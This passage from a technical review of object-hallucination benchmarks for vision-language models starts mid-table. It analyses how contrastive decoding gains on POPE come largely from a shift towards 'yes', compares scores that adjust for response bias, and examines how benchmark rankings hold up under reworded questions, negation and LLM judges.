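| Jeong and colleagues | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 4.5 | 20.3 | 87.9 |
| *SAVAA* | LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 7.8 | 49.2 | 88.7 |
| *SAVAA* | Qwen3-VL-8B | 7.7 | 59.2 | 91.7 |
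| *SAVAA* | InternVL3.5-8B | 7.5 | 62.2 | 90.5 |

In the first group, LLaVA-1.5 scored best on descriptions and worst on yes-or-no questions. But on the other description test, which used COCO images and CHAIR scores, the models ranked in the same order as on AMBER's questions, with Qwen2.5-VL first, InstructBLIP second and LLaVA-1.5 last. Qwen2.5-VL's low CHAIR rate may partly reflect caution, because its F1 on those descriptions was 70.8%, about ten points below LLaVA-1.5's.

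In the second group, Qwen3-VL and InternVL3.5, both from 2025, answered questions better than the older LLaVA-NeXT, but more of their descriptions contained an invented object. They also mentioned about 74% of the objects in the photos, compared with 64% for LLaVA-NeXT, and a slightly smaller share of the objects they mentioned were invented. The increase in descriptions with an invented object therefore looks more like an effect of fuller descriptions than a conflict between describing and answering. Each group has only three models, so two unrelated rankings would be identical one time in six.

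Testing one model both ways, before and after a change, avoids the problem of comparing a few very different models. Kaul and colleagues retrained LLaVA v1.5 to list present and absent objects before each task. Its THRONE score rose from 66.8% to 84.1%, while its F1 on POPE rose only from 86.1% to 86.7%. When the retrained model skipped the list at test time, its THRONE score was still 78.6%, but its POPE score fell to 84.8%. Some of the gain on THRONE may come from learning which objects COCO's annotators label, since the training lists used COCO's labels.

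Without retraining the model, Jeong and colleagues lowered the probability of words for which they found unusually weak support in the image. This reduced LLaVA-1.5's per-object CHAIR rate from 15.6% to 12.7% and left its accuracy and F1 on AMBER's questions unchanged. In their tests, PAI, an earlier method that strengthens attention to the image, lowered the same model's per-caption rate from 52.6% to 42.4% but also lowered its F1 on the questions from 74.8% to 18.9%. PAI did not cause such a drop in InstructBLIP or Qwen2.5-VL, so the drop may come from how PAI interacts with LLaVA-1.5 or from the settings used.

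## Contrastive decoding: higher accuracy from saying yes more often, and scores that adjust for it

Contrastive decoding is a way of choosing a model's words that aims to reduce hallucination without retraining. Its developers reported clear gains on POPE. Later studies traced much of the gain to the model saying "yes" more often, which on POPE's COCO questions corrects more misses than it adds hallucinations. Several standard scores are meant to correct for this bias, but on a test with equal numbers of present and absent objects, most of them rank models exactly as accuracy does.

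### How the method works

Before writing each word, a vision-language model gives every candidate a raw score, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities. Contrastive decoding calculates the logits twice, once with the normal input and once with a degraded input that should make the model rely more on habit, such as expecting a sink in a bathroom. It then adds the difference:

new logit = normal logit + α × (normal logit − degraded logit)

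The strength α is usually 1. In theory, a word that the model favours out of habit has a similar logit with both inputs and gains little, while a word with support in the image gains a lot. The main versions differ in how they degrade the input:

- **VCD** (Visual Contrastive Decoding) adds noise to the image.
- **ICD** (Instruction Contrastive Decoding) adds a misleading instruction, for example that the model is a confused object detector.
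- **SID** (Self-Introspective Decoding) keeps only the parts of the image that received the least attention.
- **AvisC** (Attentional Vision Calibration) keeps only the parts that received unusually high attention.

*Revisit What You See* (Cho and Kim, 2025) provides some evidence for the theory. Cho and Kim had Qwen2.5-VL-7B describe 500 COCO photos, then recalculated its scores for the same text without the image. With the image, the highest-scoring real object averaged 24.5 and the highest-scoring absent object 20.2. Without it, the absent object led by 22.7 to 21.8. But at the 190 points where the model had named an absent object, the absent object's lead was about as large without the image (35.2 to 30.3) as with it (36.4 to 32.0). If these scores are logits, contrasting the two inputs would shrink the average lead only from 4.4 to 3.9, too little to change most of the errors.

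### More correct answers and more hallucinations

*The Mirage of Performance Gains* (Yin, Si and Wang, 2025) tested VCD and SID on LLaVA-1.5-7B with greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most probable word. On POPE's random COCO questions, VCD raised accuracy from 87.1% to 88.6% and the yes-rate from 39.2% to 46.4%.

When half the questions are about present objects, these two figures are enough to calculate recall and the false-positive rate. With accuracy a, yes-rate y, recall R and false-positive rate f,

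a = (R + 1 − f) / 2 and y = (R + f) / 2

Adding the two equations gives recall, R = a + y − ½, and subtracting them gives the false-positive rate, f = y − a + ½. The false-positive rate was 0.392 − 0.871 + 0.5 = 2.1% without VCD and 0.464 − 0.886 + 0.5 = 7.8% with it. With VCD, the model answered "yes" for almost four times as many absent objects, but its accuracy still went up because recall rose from 76.3% to 85.0%. Over 3,000 questions, VCD produced about 130 fewer misses and 85 more hallucinations.

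The table shows the same calculation for more of the results. GQA is another photo collection with POPE-style questions. The last two rows of each group are controls that Yin and colleagues designed only to raise the yes-rate. One adds "Answer Yes if possible" to the prompt, and the other changes the answer to "yes" whenever the probabilities of "yes" and "no" are close.

| Questions | Method | Accuracy | Yes-rate | Recall | False-positive rate |
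|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO random | plain greedy | 87.1% | 39.2% | 76.3% | 2.1% |
| | VCD | 88.6% | 46.4% | 85.0% | 7.8% |
| | SID | 87.9% | 42.3% | 80.2% | 4.4% |
| | "yes" prompt | 87.6% | 40.2% | 77.8% | 2.6% |
| | close calls to "yes" | 89.6% | 44.2% | 83.8% | 4.6% |
| GQA adversarial | plain greedy | 80.9% | 54.0% | 84.9% | 23.1% |
| | VCD | 78.0% | 63.3% | 91.3% | 35.3% |
| | SID | 79.9% | 57.8% | 87.7% | 27.9% |
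| | "yes" prompt | 80.5% | 55.9% | 86.4% | 25.4% |
| | close calls to "yes" | 76.4% | 65.9% | 92.3% | 39.5% |

Every method that added "yes" answers helped on the COCO questions, where the model initially leaned towards "no", but hurt on the GQA questions, where it already answered "yes" too often. On COCO, changing close calls to "yes" even gave higher accuracy and fewer hallucinations than VCD.

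Contrastive decoding shifts answers toward "yes" because the noisy image shifts them toward "no". The model reported fewer objects with a noisy image, although the theory requires it to report extra ones, and its yes-rate on the COCO questions fell to 28.2%. Suppose the logit for "yes" is 0.5 below the logit for "no" with the normal image and 2 below it with the noisy one. With α = 1, the new difference is −0.5 + (−0.5 + 2) = +1, so the answer changes from "no" to "yes".

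Errors in COCO's labels probably make VCD's benefit look larger than it is. RePOPE found that many of the objects POPE counts as present are not in the photos, so for some of the 130 misses that VCD appears to fix, the new "yes" may be a hallucination that matches a wrong label.

### Turning sampling into greedy choice

Many of the original gains came from comparisons that used sampling, in which the model picks each word at random according to its probability. Sampling is a poor way to answer yes-or-no questions. In an example from Yin and colleagues, LLaVA-1.5 is asked about a cell phone that isn't in the photo and gives "no" a probability of 91.2%. Sampling wrongly answers "yes" the other 8.8% of the time, while greedy decoding, which picks the most probable word, always answers "no". On the random COCO questions, sampling scored 83.6% and greedy decoding 87.1%.

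Contrastive methods include a plausibility constraint, which removes every word whose probability is less than a fixed fraction β of the most likely word's. At the usual β of 0.1, the cut-off in the cell phone example is 9.1%, so the constraint removes "yes" and the model is certain to answer "no". The constraint uses only the probabilities from the normal input, so it doesn't depend on the contrast.

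Yin and colleagues tested the constraint alone. On the GQA questions, it raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy by 1.2 to 1.6 points, compared with 1.3 to 2.8 points for full VCD. Their conclusion that the constraint accounts for nearly all of the gain holds for the popular and adversarial versions with this model, but with the 13B model the constraint's gain was only between half and three quarters of VCD's. On COCO's random questions, it accounted for 1.8 points of VCD's 4.2-point gain, and most of the rest probably came from the higher yes-rate. Unlike the shift towards "yes", the constraint reduced both kinds of error on these questions, raising recall from 73.4% to 75.2% and lowering the false-positive rate from 6.2% to 4.4%. Greedy decoding gives a larger improvement without a second calculation.

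*Self-Introspective Decoding* (Huo, Xu and colleagues, 2024), which introduced SID, also reports that without the constraint, the older methods VCD and ICD scored 83.3% and 82.7% on random questions, below the 84.9% of plain sampling. It reports gains for SID even under greedy decoding, from 88.8% to 89.3% on random questions and from 79.3% to 83.3% on adversarial ones. But Yin and colleagues found that SID lost 1.3 points on the adversarial COCO questions.

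The scores from Huo and colleagues are hard to reconcile with the design of POPE. When half the questions are about present objects, recall (R) can be calculated from accuracy (a) and F1 as R = F1 × (1 − a) / (1 − F1). SID's published scores imply a recall of about 91% on the random version and 79% on the adversarial one. Both versions ask the same questions about present objects, so a model that decodes greedily should have the same recall on both. Yin and colleagues' results fit this, with a recall of 85.0% for VCD on all three versions. Either the settings changed between Huo and colleagues' runs or some of their numbers are wrong.

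### One constant for every question

To correct hallucinations, contrastive decoding has to treat questions about absent objects differently from questions about present ones. It adds a different amount on each question to the model's margin, which is the logit for "yes" minus the logit for "no". In *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs*, Bendre, Gupta and colleagues (2026) tested whether these differences matter by adding the same constant to LLaVA-1.5-7B's margin on all 9,000 POPE questions on COCO. The constant uses no information about any photo.

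The best constant, 0.84, gave an accuracy of 86.86%, compared with 85.49% for plain greedy decoding and 85.89% for SID, the best contrastive method. Adding 0.84 lowers the threshold for answering "yes" from 50% to about 30% of the combined probability of "yes" and "no".

Bendre and colleagues chose this constant using the same questions they scored it on, which gives it a slight advantage. In a stricter comparison, they also replaced each method's varying shifts with that method's average shift.

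| Method | Accuracy with its own shifts | Accuracy with its average shift on every question |
|---|---|---|
| VCD | 85.04% | 86.48% |
| ICD | 85.04% | 84.93% |
| SID | 85.89% | 86.43% |

Nobody tuned these averages for accuracy, but two of the three, those from VCD and SID, still did better than the methods they came from. In those two methods, then, the variation from question to question made the answers worse.

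They also looked at the 257 absent objects that the model had said "yes" to before VCD was applied. A useful correction would push these answers towards "no", but VCD pushed 96.5% of them further towards "yes", by nearly as much as it pushed correct "yes" answers. SID was more selective, adding 1.61 to the average margin of the hallucinated answers and 3.11 to that of the correct ones. This part of the study covers only questions the model had answered "yes", so it doesn't show whether the contrast helps the model find objects it had missed. The test with constants covers all the questions, but only one model, from 2023.

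### Descriptions and multiple-choice questions

A bias towards answering "yes" can't help a model that describes a photo in its own words, so descriptions are a fairer test of the theory. Bendre and colleagues had three models describe 500 COCO photos. The table gives CHAIR's per-caption hallucination rate, with β set to 0.1 wherever the constraint applies.

| Method | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | InternVL3-8B |
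|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 57.4% | 31.2% | 33.5% |
| VCD | 57.2% | 28.8% | 33.5% |
| SID | 51.8% | 29.6% | 33.2% |
| Sampling with the constraint only | 53.4% | 23.5% | 29.7% |
| Greedy | 50.0% | 22.8% | 29.4% |

Both contrastive methods match or beat plain sampling on every model, but greedy decoding beats both. The constraint alone also beats the full methods, except SID on LLaVA-1.5. When Bendre and colleagues replaced VCD's adjustments on LLaVA-1.5 with random noise of the same average size and spread, the rate fell from 57.2% to 51.4%. The same swap made almost no difference with SID. When Yin and colleagues applied the contrast on top of greedy decoding, the per-caption rate rose from 21.6% to 25.4% with VCD and to 24.9% with SID.

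*CONCOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports the best result for contrastive decoding on descriptions. On AMBER, SID lowered LLaVA-1.5-7B's average share of hallucinated objects from 10.6% to 8.0%, and the share of descriptions with a hallucination from 46.4% to 39.0%. ICD lowered them to 8.9% and 40.2%. Coverage of the objects in the photos rose from 50.7% to 52.2% with SID and 51.5% with ICD, so neither method reduced hallucinations by leaving out more of those objects. VCD and AvisC brought no clear improvement. However, the comparison was with plain sampling, and the results in the table above suggest that greedy decoding might have done as well.

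Chen and colleagues also built a multiple-choice test in which the model picks the one object out of five that is in the photo, so it can't gain accuracy by saying "yes" more often. LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy rose from 71.1% to 77.5% with ICD, 81.5% with SID and 83.1% with AvisC, but fell to 69.2% with VCD. The large gains from the other three methods show that contrastive methods don't all behave like VCD.

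This test also used sampling, and the formula itself can make sampling less random. If the degraded input gave all five objects the same logit, contrastive decoding with α = 1 would double the differences between the normal logits. The object with the highest logit would stay the same, but sampling would pick it more often. The methods would have to beat greedy decoding on the same questions to show that the contrast helps identify objects.

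### Scores that correct for guessing and uneven labels

VCD on the random COCO questions is a good test case for adjusted scores, because its accuracy rose while its false-positive rate nearly quadrupled. F1 does not reflect the increase in false positives, since it rose from 85.5% to 88.2%, a larger gain than in accuracy. Papers on new contrastive methods still use F1. For example, *Beyond Logits* (2026) reports it alongside accuracy, precision and recall on POPE.

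In the formulas below, π is the share of questions that ask about an object in the image, and z converts a rate into standard deviations from the mean of a normal distribution, so z(50%) = 0 and z(84%) ≈ 1.

| Score | Formula | What it corrects | What it cannot correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correction for guessing | 2a − 1 | the half of blind guesses that are right by luck | a lean towards one answer, uneven labels |
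| Balanced accuracy | (R + 1 − f) / 2 | uneven numbers of present and absent objects | a lean towards one answer |
| Youden's J | R − f | the same, with chance set to 0 | a lean towards one answer |
| Cohen's kappa | (a − e) / (1 − e), where e = πy + (1 − π)(1 − y) | agreement expected by chance at the model's yes-rate | changes in the share of present objects |
| Sensitivity index d′ | z(R) − z(f) | a lean, if the evidence follows two equal bell curves | departures from that assumption |
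| Area under the ROC curve (AUC) | chance that a present object gets a higher margin than an absent one | a lean of any size | a badly chosen cut-off in actual use |

The next table applies all six to plain greedy decoding and VCD. The last two columns are calculated with the same recall and false-positive rate, but with three absent objects for every present one. The AUC values are estimated from d′ because Yin and colleagues report answers but not margins.

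| Score | Plain, even split | VCD, even split | Plain, 1 in 4 present | VCD, 1 in 4 present |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 87.1% | 88.6% | 92.5% | 90.4% |
| Correction for guessing | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| Balanced accuracy | 87.1% | 88.6% | 87.1% | 88.6% |
| Youden's J | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.77 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| d′ | 2.75 | 2.46 | 2.75 | 2.46 |
| AUC (estimated) | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.96 |

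On the even split, the first five rows all favour VCD, and they would agree with each other whatever the numbers were. When π is one half, the chance agreement e in kappa is also one half whatever the yes-rate, so kappa equals 2a − 1. J and the correction for guessing also equal 2a − 1, and balanced accuracy equals a. Reporting kappa or balanced accuracy alongside accuracy on POPE therefore adds no information.

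With uneven labels, balanced accuracy and J are still higher with VCD because they depend only on the two rates. Kappa is now lower with VCD, even though the model behaves the same way, because hallucinations count for more of the total. Whether VCD is an improvement therefore depends on how often a user would ask about absent objects, which none of these scores measures.

Measuring the bias toward "yes" or "no" directly doesn't settle the matter either. *HallusionBench* (2023) reports the yes-rate minus the true share of "yes" answers, which should be near 0, and the share of a model's errors that are false "yes" answers, which should be near 50%. VCD moves LLaVA-1.5's yes-rate difference from −10.8 to −3.6 points and its share of false "yes" errors from 8% to 34%. This makes the model less biased, but its original bias was toward "no", which avoids hallucinations.

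### Separating skill from a lean towards yes

The sensitivity index comes from signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people detect faint signals. Each question produces some amount of evidence that the object is there, and the model says "yes" if the evidence exceeds a cut-off. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), which applies the theory to language models' decisions to act, defines d′ as the distance between the evidence for signal and noise, measured in units of their spread. A second number, the criterion c, gives the position of the cut-off:

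c = −½ × (z(R) + z(f))

A positive c means the model leans towards answering "no". *Machine Psychometrics* (2026) points out that a model can hallucinate because it can't tell present objects from absent ones or because its cut-off for answering "yes" is too low, and that the two problems need different remedies.

For plain greedy decoding on the COCO questions, z(76.3%) = 0.72 and z(2.1%) = −2.03, so d′ = 2.75 and c = 0.66. With VCD, d′ falls to 2.46 and c to 0.19, which means the cut-off moved towards "yes" and the model also got somewhat worse at telling present objects from absent ones. On the GQA questions, d′ hardly changes (1.77 to 1.74) while c falls from −0.15 to −0.49, so the shift towards "yes" can explain the whole loss of accuracy there.

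Calculating d′ from a single pair of rates assumes that the evidence for present and absent objects follows normal distributions with equal spread. *Collinear features impair visual detection by rats* (2011) also names this assumption as the basis of the index. The control that changes close calls to "yes" tests the assumption, because it moves only the cut-off and should leave d′ at 2.75, but d′ falls to 2.67. VCD's drop is more than three times as large, but VCD also moved the cut-off further. If the line from plain decoding through the control is extended in z units, moving the cut-off alone would give a recall of about 88% at VCD's false-positive rate, compared with the 85% VCD reached.

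The results from Bendre and colleagues provide another check on the equal-spread assumption. Over all 9,000 questions, plain decoding had a recall of 76.7% and a false-positive rate of 5.7%, which gives a d′ of 2.31. Under the assumption, the best possible cut-off would then reach an accuracy of 87.6%. Their best constant reached 86.9%, so the assumption slightly overestimates the accuracy but is usable.

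Unlike kappa, d′ can change a ranking on an even split. These are the POPE results for LLaVA-1.5-7B from Chen and colleagues, who used sampling:

| Method | Accuracy | Recall | False-positive rate | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SID | 84.7% | 78.3% | 8.9% | 2.13 |
| AvisC | 84.5% | 76.0% | 7.0% | 2.18 |
| VCD | 83.1% | 76.6% | 10.4% | 1.99 |
| Plain sampling | 83.1% | 74.4% | 8.1% | 2.05 |
| ICD | 82.9% | 72.9% | 7.0% | 2.08 |

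ICD has the lowest accuracy but a higher d′ than plain sampling. VCD matches plain sampling on accuracy but has the lowest d′. AvisC moves ahead of SID on d′, although the gap of 0.05 is about the size of the sampling error. AvisC also both raised recall and lowered the false-positive rate, which a shift towards "yes" can't do. But Bendre and colleagues measured plain greedy decoding on the same model and questions, and it had higher recall and a lower false-positive rate than AvisC. This comparison is only rough, because their setup may have differed in other ways.

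A false-positive rate of exactly 0 or a recall of exactly 100% makes d′ infinite. *How Finely Can Vision-Language Models See Biology?* avoids this by replacing each rate x/n with (x + 0.5)/(n + 1). On POPE's 1,500 absent objects, a model with no false positives would get a false-positive rate of 0.03%. When the rate is this close to 0, one or two answers can still change d′ a good deal.

AUC does not depend on an assumption about how the evidence is distributed. The ROC curve plots recall (R) against the false-positive rate (f) at every possible cut-off, and the area under it is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. Adding a constant to every margin doesn't change the order of the questions, so it doesn't change the AUC. AUC is therefore the cleanest test of whether a method does more than move the cut-off. Calculating it requires the margins, however, so it can't be used for models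 that return only text. Software that receives only "yes" and "no" answers will still report an AUC, but with a single cut-off the area is (1 + R − f) / 2, which is balanced accuracy.

A model with a high AUC can still hallucinate often in practice, because users see its answers at only one cut-off, which can shift with the wording of the question. Scoring questions in pairs is another way to keep a model that always answers "yes" from earning credit.

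None of these scores can correct for answers that a program has misread. In the audit by Jayakumar and Thilak, one way of reading LLaVA-1.5's output compared the logits of two spellings of "yes" and "no" that the model never produced. On the adversarial questions, this raised the apparent yes-rate from 45.2% to 76.0% and lowered d′, calculated from the audit's counts, from 1.95 to 1.58. The audit also surveyed six papers on reducing hallucination. They report F1 scores between 73.5% and 82.1% for the unmodified model on these questions, and none of them states how it read the answers.

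## Six benchmarks retested with repeated and reworded questions

Adjusted scores correct for a lean towards "yes", but they don't show whether a benchmark would rank the models in the same order on a second run or with reworded questions. Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring the Measurers*, checked this for six benchmarks, using methods psychologists developed for checking questionnaires. They ran 20 versions of nine open models from 2023, including LLaVA-1.5, InstructBLIP and Qwen-VL.

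The six benchmarks were POPE, AMBER's yes-or-no questions, AMBER's description task, OpenCHAIR, MMHal-Bench and GAVIE. OpenCHAIR extends CHAIR to objects outside the 80 COCO categories. MMHal-Bench and GAVIE use open-ended questions, and a language model grades the answers. This study used GPT-4o as the grader.

### Four checks and their results

Three of the four checks use the Pearson correlation (r in the table) between two lists of scores for the same 20 models. S is always the list of original scores.

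| Check | Formula | What it compares |
|---|---|---|
| Test-retest reliability | r(S, S_retest) | two runs of the same questions with different random seeds |
| Parallel-forms reliability | r(S, S_parallel) | the original questions and a reworded version |
| Content validity | valid items / all items checked | each question and its label with what people see in the image |
| Criterion validity | r(S, S_human) | automatic scores and human scores for the same answers |

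Yan and colleagues used random samples of each benchmark for the two validity checks, because people had to do the work.

| Benchmark | Test-retest | Parallel-forms | Content | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| POPE | 0.9996 | 0.36 | 84% | 0.96 |
| AMBER, yes-or-no questions | 0.9986 | 0.36 | 90% | 0.93 |
| AMBER, descriptions | 0.94 | 0.53 | 74% | 0.88 |
| OpenCHAIR | 0.99 | 0.55 | 76% | 0.68 |
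| MMHal-Bench | 0.88 | 0.88 | 79% | 0.75 |
| GAVIE | 0.91 | 0.91 | 88% | 0.79 |

POPE gave almost identical scores when repeated, but those scores correlated only weakly with its scores on reworded questions. MMHal-Bench was less stable when repeated, and rewording its questions made it no less stable, so its instability has little to do with wording. Yan and colleagues attribute this instability mainly to the judge model, which may grade similar answers differently. But a new random seed can also change the answers themselves. To separate the two causes, the researchers would have had to grade the same stored answers twice.

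The content validity of POPE fits the finding from RePOPE that about 14.5% of its labels are wrong or ambiguous.

With 20 models, only large differences between these correlations can be detected. The usual approximation gives a 95% interval of −0.10 to 0.69 for POPE's parallel-forms figure, 0.12 to 0.79 for AMBER's descriptions and 0.72 to 0.95 for MMHal-Bench. The true uncertainty is larger, because many of the 20 are versions of the same model. MMHal-Bench probably does better than POPE on this check, but the gap between POPE and AMBER's descriptions could be due to chance.

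POPE's criterion validity of 0.96 is unsurprising, because a person who checks a "yes" or "no" answer does nearly the same thing as the program. It would be higher still if some models didn't add an explanation that contradicts their answer. The weak correlation between POPE and THRONE makes it doubtful that POPE predicts hallucination in descriptions, and a high criterion validity doesn't show that it does.

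The comparison was harder for the description benchmarks because people marked anything in a description that conflicted with the image, including wrong colours and positions, while CHAIR and OpenCHAIR count only objects. This difference may partly explain OpenCHAIR's 0.68.

### What the negated questions test

Yan and colleagues reworded the open questions with synonyms, but they negated the yes-or-no questions. "Is there a dog in the image?" might become "Is there no dog in the image?", which reverses the correct answer. Negation changes a question much more than a synonym does, so POPE's 0.36 and MMHal-Bench's 0.88 don't measure stability under the same conditions.

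They attribute POPE's low figure to response bias, the tendency of some models to say "yes" and others "no" whatever the question. Their results for four models allow a test of this explanation because, as with contrastive decoding, accuracy and yes-rate are enough to calculate how often a model said "yes" about each kind of object. Each cell gives the figure for the original questions, then for the negated ones.

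| Model | Accuracy | "Yes" when the object is present | "Yes" when the object is absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-VL-7B | 79.1% → 50.0% | 61.6% → 2.1% | 3.4% → 2.1% |
| Otter | 66.1% → 46.1% | 92.0% → 84.3% | 59.8% → 76.5% |
| MiniGPT-4 (Llama 2) | 54.8% → 46.3% | 93.1% → 85.5% | 83.5% → 78.1% |
| MiniGPT-4 (Vicuna-7B) | 54.8% → 49.7% | 25.0% → 18.7% | 15.4% → 18.1% |

A model that recognises objects and handles the negation correctly should say "yes" far more often when the object is absent than when it is present. None of the four models did, and Otter and the Llama 2 version of MiniGPT-4 said "yes" somewhat more often when the object was present, as if they had partly ignored the negation.

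Response bias is a reasonable explanation for the Llama 2 version of MiniGPT-4, which answered "yes" to most questions of both kinds, but not for Qwen-VL. On the original questions, Qwen-VL leaned towards "no" but still distinguished present objects from absent ones fairly well. On the negated questions, it answered "no" about 98% of the time whether the object was present or absent. Bias alone would not have erased the difference, so the negation itself must have confused the model or prompted it to answer "no".

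AMBER's yes-or-no questions allow a similar check. A model that always gives the same answer to a question and to its negation gets one of the two right, so its accuracies on the original and negated questions add up to 100%. The sums were 99.9% and 102.0% for the two versions of MiniGPT-4, 103.3% for Otter and 120.1% for Qwen-VL. If Qwen-VL had been as accurate on the negated questions as on the original ones, its sum would have been 152%.

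Vision-language models also have trouble with negation in tests where a bias towards "yes" can't affect the result. For *NegVQA*, Zhang, Su and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o negate 7,379 questions from existing image benchmarks, for example turning "Who wrote this book?" into "Who did not write this book?" Each model tested chose between two answers. Across 20 models, accuracy averaged 29.7 percentage points lower on the negated questions than on the originals. The best model, Qwen2-VL-72B, fell from 92.2% to 72.7%, while people answered 89% of a sample of 100 negated questions correctly.

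Zhang and colleagues suggest that training is one cause, since only 1.1% of the conversations used to fine-tune LLaVA contain the word "not". They also found that in some model families, performance fell as models got larger, then rose again in the largest ones. A model that ignores "not" gets more negated questions wrong as it improves on the original questions.

Some of the difficulty with negation is unrelated to images. *How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) tested text-only models, which completed 89% to 97% of plain prompts correctly but only 53% to 64% of negated ones. Newer models still have this difficulty. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026), GPT-5.6 Luna changed its answer in only 61% of cases when a question about a GQA image was negated, and Qwen3.5-9B did so in 55%.

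Alhamoud, Alshammari and colleagues (2025) found in *Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation* that models performed near chance on many tasks with negated captions. But they mostly tested CLIP-type models, which match images to captions and don't write answers, so their results are less relevant to POPE.

Negation also makes a low correlation likely for a statistical reason. The four models' accuracies ranged from 54.8% to 79.1% on the original POPE questions, but only from 46.1% to 50.0% on the negated ones. If most of the other 16 models also scored near 50% on the negated questions, much of their order was due to chance.

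The 0.36 therefore shows that a POPE score poorly predicts how a model answers negated questions, but it is weak evidence that the score would change under ordinary rewording. Such changes do happen. In the DASH study, for example, PaliGemma answered two wordings very differently. But a fair comparison with MMHal-Bench would replace POPE's questions with synonymous ones.

### One instruction, ten words or a hundred

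For the description tasks, Yan and colleagues replaced "Describe the image." with "Provide a description of the image." The two instructions mean the same thing, but one version of InstructBLIP averaged 105 words with the first and 10 with the second. For AMBER, the table gives the share of mentioned objects that were invented, with the average description length in brackets.

| Model | "Describe the image." | "Provide a description of the image." |
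|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP (Flan-T5-XXL) | 15.1% (105 words) | 3.7% (10 words) |
| InstructBLIP (Vicuna-7B) | 8.5% (81 words) | 3.1% (11 words) |
| InternLM-XComposer-VL-7B | 10.9% (56 words) | 4.4% (23 words) |
| Otter | 10.2% (47 words) | 12.8% (63 words) |

Longer descriptions contain more invented objects, so the rewording helped the models that responded to it with shorter ones. The Flan-T5 version of InstructBLIP rose from last of the four models to second, while Otter fell from second to last. On OpenCHAIR, no version of InstructBLIP ranked in the top five under the first instruction, but three did under the second.

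Unlike negation, this rewording doesn't change what the model is asked, so the low correlations of 0.53 and 0.55 are better evidence of unreliable scores than POPE's 0.36. Estimating each model's rate at a fixed length, as Wei and colleagues did for CHAIR, would probably raise the 0.53 and 0.55 correlations.

### How the judge grades an answer

*Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF* (Sun, Shen and colleagues, 2023) introduced MMHal-Bench. It has 96 questions, one for each combination of eight question types and 12 object topics such as animals, food and furniture. The question types include attributes, counting, spatial relations and the photo's environment. Only 12 questions are specifically about something absent, so the total score covers much more than object hallucination.

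The original judge, GPT-4, could not see images. It received the question, the model's answer, the names of objects in the photo and a correct reference answer written by a person. It graded the model's answer from 0 to 6, and a grade below 3 counts as a hallucination. In one example, the question is where a photo that includes a sign welcoming visitors to Houston was taken, and the reference answer is an airport in Houston. If a model also names the airport and describes a baggage claim area, the judge can't tell from the reference answer whether those details are correct.

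The 94% agreement with people that other papers cite for this benchmark covers only whether an answer contained a hallucination, not what score it deserved. Sun and colleagues measured it on answers from only two models. GPT-4 marked 84% of one model's answers and 61% of the other's as hallucinated. If people marked similar shares, a judge that marked every answer as hallucinated would have agreed with them about 72% of the time. Agreement of 94% is still much better than that, but it doesn't show that the judge can distinguish a score of 2 from a 4, or rank 20 models.

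Yan and colleagues tested that harder task and found a correlation of 0.75 with human scores. Random variation between runs doesn't fully explain the shortfall, because a test with a reliability of 0.88 could in theory reach a correlation of √0.88, or 0.94, with perfectly reliable human scores. But the comparison used only a sample of the questions, which adds more noise.

The choice of questions and the grading rule also favour some models. Sun and colleagues kept questions that made the original LLaVA-13B hallucinate, and that model then got the lowest score of the 11 they tested. They also warn that short or evasive answers can get high grades.

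GAVIE needs no reference answer for most of its questions. In *Mitigating Hallucination in Large Multi-Modal Models via Robust Instruction Tuning*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023) took photos from Visual Genome, a collection in which people described individual regions of each image. The judge receives these descriptions and the position of each region instead of the photo, so it can mistake a real object for an invented one if nobody described it. The judge scores each answer from 0 to 10 for accuracy and separately for relevance, meaning how directly the answer follows the instruction.

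Liu and colleagues had three experts rate answers from six models. On the published figures, two experts ranked the models in the same order as GAVIE's accuracy score, and the third swapped one pair. All three put Liu and colleagues' own model first. This agreement looks better than the correlation of 0.79 that Yan and colleagues found, but six models with widely spread accuracy scores, from 0.91 to 6.58, are easier to rank than 20 models, many of them similar.

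The paper's evidence that the judge is stable is inconsistent. The judge graded each answer five times, and the paper reports standard deviations between 0.65 and 2.46 points, yet it also says that an answer's scores always stayed within one band, such as 6 to 8. Five scores between 6 and 8 can't have a standard deviation above about 1.1. Either some answers crossed bands, or the published deviations also include differences between answers.

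GAVIE's ranking changed substantially between the two runs by Yan and colleagues. Only LLaVA-1.5-13B and one version of InstructBLIP were in the top five both times. A larger version of InstructBLIP came second in one run with 5.79 points but missed the top five in the other, where the fifth-placed model scored 5.44. The larger InstructBLIP's scores therefore differed by at least 0.35 points, more than the 0.28 points between first and fifth place in the run where it missed the top five.

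### The same benchmark with other judges and averages

Papers that use MMHal-Bench now differ in which model they use as the judge and which score they report. Sun and colleagues used GPT-4 and reported both the average grade and the share of answers with a hallucination. *Mitigating Hallucination in Vision-Language Models through Barrier-Regulated Adaptive Closed-form Steering* (Jana, Mittal and Singh, 2026) uses GPT-4o and compares methods by the average grade. *DreamRealm* (Cui, Chai and colleagues, 2026) uses Qwen3.8-flash and reports the share of grades below 3.

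Both recent papers tested visual contrastive decoding on LLaVA-1.5-7B. Jana and colleagues report an average grade of 2.62, and Cui and colleagues report a hallucination rate of 54.17%. Even with the same judge, nobody could convert one figure into the other, because an average of 2.62 could mean a rate of about 13% if every grade was 0 or 3, or about 85% if every grade was 2 or 6.

The average grade and the hallucination rate can also rank models differently. For the original results, Sun and colleagues trained a 13B model first on example answers and then with human feedback. The feedback raised the average grade from 2.43 to 2.53, but the hallucination rate also rose, from 55% to 57%. That rise is about two of the 96 answers, so either ranking could easily change in another run.

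Papers that compare methods often report small differences on this benchmark. Jana and colleagues found that contrastive decoding raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's average grade from 2.57 to 2.62. Over 96 answers, this is a total gain of about five grade points, less than if a single answer had moved from 0 to 6.

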